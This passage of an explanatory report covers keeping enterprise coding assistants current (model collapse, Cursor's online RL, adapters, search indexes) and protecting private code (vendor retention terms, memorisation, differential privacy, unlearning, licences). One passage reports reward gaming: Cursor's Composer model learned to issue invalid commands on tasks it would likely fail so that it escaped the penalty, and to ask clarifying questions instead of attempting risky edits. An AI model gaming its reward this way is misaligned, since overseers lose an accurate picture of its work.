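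| Model | At the start | After five rounds, no filter | After five rounds, best filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 |

Every model got worse under every filter. Qwen2.5-Coder started with the highest score and fell the most. In its fifth round, the compile check raised the share of selected programs that ran from 33% to 90%. The model's score was nevertheless far below where it started, because a program that runs can give the wrong answer.

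Song and colleagues also show why a model is a poor judge of its own code. If the model writes program c with probability p(c), and the filter accepts that program with probability r(c), the selected programs follow

q(c) = p(c) × r(c) ÷ Z,

where Z is the share of all programs that the filter accepts. Suppose the model approves everything it tends to write at the same rate, say 90%. Then r(c) and Z are both 0.9 and cancel out, so q(c) equals p(c) and the filter has no effect. In the experiment, the approval scores that one of these filters gave rose while the share of correct programs fell.

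A firm's real data is much better than the experiment's, because developers edit what the assistant writes, some of it fails tests, and people still write some of the code themselves. Reinforcement learning also trains models on their own output successfully, because it uses tests to determine which attempts to reward. The experiment therefore shows the risk of training a model to copy unchecked output, but it doesn't predict what will happen at firms that review and test their code. As inexpensive precautions, a firm can record which changes came from AI, and give more weight to lines that developers corrected and to code that has survived for months.

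### Learning from what developers accept

Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, updates its models far more often than a quarterly cycle would. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe the method for its completion model in September 2025. The model gets a reward of 0.75 when a developer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the developer rejects it and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

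0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is above zero only when p is more than 25%. The model therefore learns to stay silent when it is likely to be wrong. The real reward also takes the size of the suggestion into account.

Cursor releases new weights, collects developers' reactions to them and trains again, and each step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions and that developers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Developers therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but are interrupted less often.

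Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, apply the idea to Cursor's agent model, Composer. Cursor can release new weights as often as every five hours, after automatic tests check whether the model has lost any abilities. In comparisons on live users, 2.3% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small, and Cursor measured them on its own product.

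The model also learned to avoid penalties without doing the work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the rate of edits falling and changed the reward.

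Frequent updates of this kind help with only part of the staleness problem. If developers keep rejecting `log_event`, the model will learn to stop suggesting it. But the model can't learn to suggest `record` from rewards unless it sometimes produces that name, which it could do if the surrounding code already calls `record`.

Few firms could gather enough reactions, either. Cursor's completion model handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. A firm with 1,000 developers who each trigger 1,000 requests a day would take about a month to reach 33 million. Cursor doesn't say how many reactions it needs for each step, but it says the signal is noisy and large batches are needed. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

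### When a better base model arrives

A new base model has different weights, so a firm can't carry its training over from the old one. A LoRA adapter, for example, consists of changes to one particular model's weights and doesn't work with another. The firm has to run the training again and may have to choose new settings. The cleaned data and the tests are still useful, although tests can also tie a company to an old model. At Google, Kini and colleagues evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro after Gemini 3 had appeared because their internal test data was most complete for the older model.

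The time needed for retraining can cancel the benefit of training a model on a firm's own code. Suppose this training makes a model 5% better at the firm's work, but the next base model is 10% better without it. The firm is then better off using the new model as released until it has finished retraining it. If retraining takes four months and a new base model arrives every six, the firm has a retrained version of the latest model for only two months in every six.

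Cursor spread its investment in one base model over more than one release. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed by reinforcement learning. Cursor then built Composer 2.5 on the same base with improved training methods. Meanwhile, it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing power. Its work on the Kimi weights won't transfer directly to that model, though the data and methods can.

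Small adapters make a restart easier. *Microfitting* (Ryan, Devine and colleagues, November 2026) trains and stores a separate adapter for each document. The base model, DeepSeek V4 Flash with 284 billion weights, never changes, and a new document can't overwrite what the system learned from an earlier one. When someone revises a document, the system trains a new adapter for that document only.

For each document, a program writes 40 practice questions with answers. The system trains on them in batches of ten documents and loads the matching adapter when someone asks about a document. The document's text also stays in the context window. In three rounds, each with ten new business documents and 200 questions, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 63.5%, 48% to 66% and 51% to 70.5%. Some of the gain came from general practice at this type of question. The researchers work for Interval, which developed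 the method.

Nobody has tested the method on code, where it would face two difficulties. First, the documents it was tested on were short, at 2,200 to 4,000 tokens, or about one source file, whereas a programming question often involves many files. Second, the adapters helped less when a question covered more items. In a separate test, they raised accuracy from 42% to 80% on questions about one to three items in a document, but only from 32% to 42% on questions about eleven to fifteen. On the latter, they also gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions the base model had answered correctly.

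The other difficulty is time. A workstation with two graphics processors takes 16.8 minutes to process a batch of ten documents, so it can process several hundred overnight. A codebase with 100,000 files would take it 117 days, and the work would have to be redone for each new base model. A firm could limit the adapters to its most heavily used files, or rent more processors.

### Leaving the model alone and updating the index

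The alternative is to leave the weights fixed and update only the search index, which software can do within minutes of a change. Developers can undo an update by restoring an old copy of the index, and a new base model can use the same index immediately.

New instructions can change an agent's behaviour without training. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested four agents on 80 tasks with old and revised versions of projects' written instructions. With the revised versions, the agents took the required action 23 percentage points more often on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 62% to 81%. The gain was about the same on tasks where every file and command in the old instructions still existed, so it didn't come only from repairing broken references.

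A model doesn't always follow new documentation that contradicts what it learned in training. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 270 real changes to Python libraries, all made after December 2023, when they assumed most of the models' knowledge ended. With only a short note about the change, the models used the new interface at least partly in 75% of cases, and 43% of that code ran. With full documentation, 66% ran. Asking the models to reason or check their work added about 11 percentage points. Most of these models are now old, and they couldn't run and correct their code as an agent would.

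The conflict may be smaller when a general model works with a firm's private code. Its training data didn't include `log_event`, so nothing in its weights contradicts the documentation for `record`. If the firm trained the model on its own code last spring, the training data included thousands of uses of `log_event`. Training on private code can therefore create the conflict that later makes retrieval less reliable, although none of these studies tested this on a private codebase.

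Stored text also becomes outdated. An index that still holds the old migration guide will return it, and an agent's saved notes from earlier tasks may describe a service that has since changed. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that labelling such notes with the version they came from helped little, because agents didn't act on the label. Making the agent read back the result of each change worked even when the documentation was incomplete, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

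For agents, most firms are better off with a fixed model and a current index, because they can adopt each new base model at once and easily correct mistakes in the index. Regular retraining is more useful for code completion and for conventions so widespread that nobody thinks to search for them, such as how the company builds its software or handles errors. Those conventions also change slowly, so a retrained model can stay current on them for months while the index supplies recently changed functions.

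## Can a firm use assistants without exposing its code?

An assistant has to receive some of a firm's private code to help with it. Retrieval sends passages of code to the model with each request, and training leaves traces of the code in the model's weights. Who can then read the code depends on who runs the model, what the contract allows and whether anyone has trained a model on it.

Suppose a developer at a bank asks a coding agent to change the rules for freezing suspicious payments, which would be useful to fraudsters. The agent's program runs on the developer's laptop, but the model usually runs elsewhere. Each call to the model therefore sends out the request, the passages the agent has opened and the output of its searches and tests.

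### On the vendor's servers

The simplest arrangement is for the vendor to host the model. Whether the vendor may train on the payment rules depends mainly on which account the developer signs in with. The table summarises GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), Anthropic's *Data policies*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Google's terms for its coding agent, Antigravity.

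| Assistant | Training on a personal account | Training on a business account |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, unless the user opts out | No |
| Claude Code | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Only with permission |
| Codex | Possible, unless the user opts out | Only if the firm opts in |
| Antigravity | Possible, unless the user changes a setting | No collection through Workspace or Google Cloud |

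The last cell is based on a passage from the terms that a user quotes in *Antigravity data training opt out*, a thread on Google's forum.

GitHub's rule for personal accounts dates from 24 April 2026. The data it covers includes prompts, accepted suggestions, the code around the cursor, file names and the repository's structure. GitHub may share this data with Microsoft, its parent company, but not with outside model developers. GitHub states, "We do not use private repository content at rest to train AI models." That protects stored files, but not the passages Copilot reads while someone works on them. GitHub excludes enterprise-owned repositories, so a contractor's private copy of the payment rules is more exposed than the bank's own.

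Even after a personal user opts out of training, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user rates an answer in it with a thumbs up or down. Codex also has a separate setting for full working environments, which the ChatGPT setting doesn't change. Some organisations restrict personal plans. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars their use with the university's code unless the user has turned training off and obtained written approval.

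Vendors also keep data they don't train on. OpenAI stores logs of requests to its API, the interface for programs, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Anthropic keeps Claude Code data for 30 days as standard on business accounts and for five years on personal accounts that allow training. According to Microsoft's *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, 2025), GitHub didn't keep prompts sent from the editor on Copilot business plans, but it kept prompts sent from elsewhere for 28 days and the coding agent's session logs for the life of the account.

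Large customers can ask for zero data retention, under which the vendor doesn't store prompts or answers after responding. Anthropic doesn't apply it to developers who sign in to Claude Code with a personal account, though a firm can restrict logins to its own organisation. Even with zero data retention, Anthropic may keep sessions for up to two years if its systems flag them. OpenAI's fine-tuning service isn't eligible, so OpenAI can keep a firm's training files until someone deletes them.

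### Why the strongest models come with logs

Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum data retention period of 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and its successors on every platform. An attacker can spread a cyberattack over many sessions and accounts so that no single request looks harmful. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, detecting such an attack requires comparing requests over time, which Anthropic can't do if it discards each one immediately.

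After banks and other regulated firms objected, Anthropic designed a system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud storage. Software scans the logs, and the customer's staff review anything it flags. OpenAI announced a similar design in August 2026, under which it would receive only the category and severity of an alert (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The logs still exist under either system, so the bank has to protect another copy of its payment rules.

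Until these systems are in general use, a firm may have to choose between the best model and the strictest privacy terms. GitHub leaves Claude Fable 5.1 switched off for business customers until an administrator accepts the retention rule (GitHub, 2026). Some enterprises are exempt, but only until the end of 2026.

### In a private cloud

If the bank already stores its code with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, it can call a model inside that company's cloud. No additional company then holds the code, provided the cloud company itself handles the requests. Products with easily confused names can differ on this. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon processes the data on Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic processes it on Claude Platform on AWS.

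Google also promises, in *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, not to train on customers' data without permission. Google's models cache data for up to 24 hours unless the customer turns this off. If Google's software detects suspicious activity, Google may store the prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default, and others can apply for an exemption.

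The 30-day rule for Anthropic's strongest models also applies when firms use them through a cloud provider. Anthropic says the logs stay within the provider's environment, but Google says customers must allow it to share data from Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic. One of the companies' pages may be out of date. A firm that cares where its logs go should get the answer in its contract.

### On the firm's own machines

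A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides who sees the prompts, how long to keep them and whether to train on them. Downloaded weights can't send data to the model's developer or anyone else by themselves, but the agent's program can, so the firm still has to restrict which sites the program may reach.

The bank gives up some capability. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. Three months can matter, since people in METR's pilot worked 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with a model released a few months earlier. But few firms adopt every new model immediately, so many could accept the delay.

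Hardware is the other cost. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least 13 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Sixteen would leave room for the text being processed. At the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier, the 16 processors would cost about $280,000 a year. At $5 per million tokens, that would buy 56 billion tokens from a vendor, or about half a million per working day for each of 500 developers.

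An agent that calls the model 40 times, with 50,000 tokens each time, uses two million tokens on one task. Heavy users could therefore save money by running the model themselves, if sixteen processors can handle the load during office hours. But hiring two engineers to maintain the system, at DORA's figure of $176,000 each, would more than double the cost.

A smaller model needs far less hardware than GPT-OSS-120B, and the fine-tuned one that Finkler and colleagues tested also completed code much faster. A firm can also use its own small model for code such as the payment rules and a vendor's agent for everything else.

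### What a trained model remembers

Code enters a model's weights only if somebody trains on it. The model may then reproduce parts of it word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Each time a passage appears in training, the model becomes more likely to output it. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it outputs the whole passage about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰). At 0.99, it does so in 61% of attempts.

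Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the beginnings of passages from its training data. They estimated that it had memorised at least 1% of the data. The share rose with model size, prompt length and the number of times a passage appeared in the data.

Code models can also reproduce their training data. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2024), Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen extracted 47% of a set of training samples from CodeGen-Mono-16B. They had chosen samples that were likely to be extractable, so the rate for ordinary code would be much lower.

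Fine-tuning on private code has a higher risk because the dataset is small and training usually goes through it several times. If forty teams have copied a file and training makes five passes, the model trains on that file 200 times. JetBrains researchers adapted the completion model Mellum to their own code and tested whether an attacker could tell which snippets had been in its training data. Their attack scored 0.90, which means that, given one snippet from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would tell them apart 90% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50. Recognising a snippet is easier than extracting it, so the score doesn't mean that 90% of the code could leak.

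### Removing copies and adding noise

Removing duplicates from training data takes little compute and works well against memorisation. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A model can still memorise a sequence that appears only once, and software that looks for exact copies misses a copied file in which someone has renamed a variable.

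Scanners also find passwords and access keys with a recognisable format, but they can miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. Changing any password that has ever been in the code is safer, because the memorised one then no longer works.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one training example. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single example, and S any set of possible trained models. A training method M is differentially private if

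P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ,

where δ is a very small number. With ε at 1, including the example makes any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With ε at 8, the factor is about 3,000, which is a weak guarantee. To achieve this, the training program limits how far each example can move the weights, then adds random noise to every step.

On Mellum, training with noise reduced the attack's score from 0.90 to 0.61, and the model completed code about as well as one trained without noise. The method needs extra computing and memory because it measures each example's effect separately. Noise also tends to hide rare patterns, which could include an internal library that only a few files use.

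The guarantee covers one example at a time, so if a secret appears in 40 examples, their combined limit is 40 times ε, which protects almost nothing. A firm therefore has to remove duplicates before adding noise. Noise also cannot hide a fact that thousands of files share, such as the name of an unannounced product, because the firm is training the model to learn widespread patterns.

### A model that answers everyone alike

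Suppose only 30 of the bank's 2,000 developers may read the payment rules. If the bank trains a completion model on its whole codebase, a developer outside that group could type `def freeze_payment(` and receive the real threshold. The weights don't record which file each fact came from, so no software can check the developer's access rights before the answer appears. Instructing the model to refuse such requests is a weak safeguard, because the developer can rephrase the request or start typing the code.

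A retrieval system can enforce developers' access rights. The index stores each passage with a list of the people allowed to read it. Before ranking the results, the search program drops the passages a developer may not open, so the model never receives them. This works only if the index is updated when permissions change, for instance when someone moves to another team. An agent should also search with the developer's own rights, because a shared account that can read everything would let it retrieve code the developer may not open.

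The bank could still train a model on the code that every developer is allowed to read. That code probably includes the common libraries and conventions where training helps most. For restricted projects, the bank could train separate adapters, the small add-on files described earlier, and load each one only for people with access. But a developer who belongs to three restricted groups would need three adapters at once, and adapters trained separately may interfere with one another.

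### Taking code back out

The bank may have to delete some code because a supplier's contract ends or a court orders it. It can delete the code from an index in minutes, but deleting it from a model is hard because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. The code's influence spreads into everything the model learns afterwards, and nobody can separate it out.

The most reliable way to remove a file from a trained model is to delete it from the training data and retrain from the original weights. This is affordable for a small model (Tencent's longest run would cost about $660 in computing) but could be very expensive for one like Google's, which was trained on a trillion tokens. The firm must also delete the old model versions it kept in case an update failed, because they were trained on the file too. If the firm uses separate adapters, it has to retrain only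 the one whose data included the file.

Unlearning aims to remove text from a model without retraining it from scratch. Further training lowers the probability of the unwanted text, while training on other data preserves the model's general abilities. The text can often still be recovered. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models unlearned in this way retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, but 83% after compression to four bits per weight, a common way of fitting a model on cheaper machines. No test of a model's answers can prove that a file is gone, since a different prompt might still bring it out. A firm that may have to delete code on demand is therefore better off keeping it in a searchable index than training a model on it.

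### Other people's code in the firm's product

Memorisation can also bring outside code into the firm. Much public code has a licence with conditions. Under the GNU General Public License, for example, anyone who distributes a program that includes the code must offer the program's source code on the same terms. If an assistant reproduces a long passage without mentioning the licence, the firm may unknowingly break the licence. In Copilot's early years, GitHub estimated that about 1% of suggestions contained a passage longer than about 150 characters that matched the training data.

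The best-known lawsuit targets the companies behind an assistant, not the firms that use it. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022 over Copilot's use of their open-source code. In 2024 the judge dismissed their claim that the companies had unlawfully removed copyright information, because they hadn't shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work, but let their claim that the companies had broken open-source licences proceed. The judge then allowed the programmers to appeal to the Ninth Circuit on whether the law on removing copyright information requires identical copies.

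Vendors offer business customers some protection against copyright claims, called an indemnity. According to jorgebalderas, Microsoft will defend a customer in court if the claim is over an unmodified Copilot suggestion. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have made similar promises to their business customers. Developers often edit what an assistant writes, so a dispute could arise over whether the lines in question count as unmodified. Even with an indemnity, the firm may have to rewrite the code.

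Copilot has a filter that blocks suggestions closely matching public code, but in November 2025 it didn't cover the coding agent. A firm that relies on agents can run its own licence scanner on every pull request. It needs the scanner even more if it runs an open-weight model itself, because such models usually come with no promise to defend the user against copyright claims.
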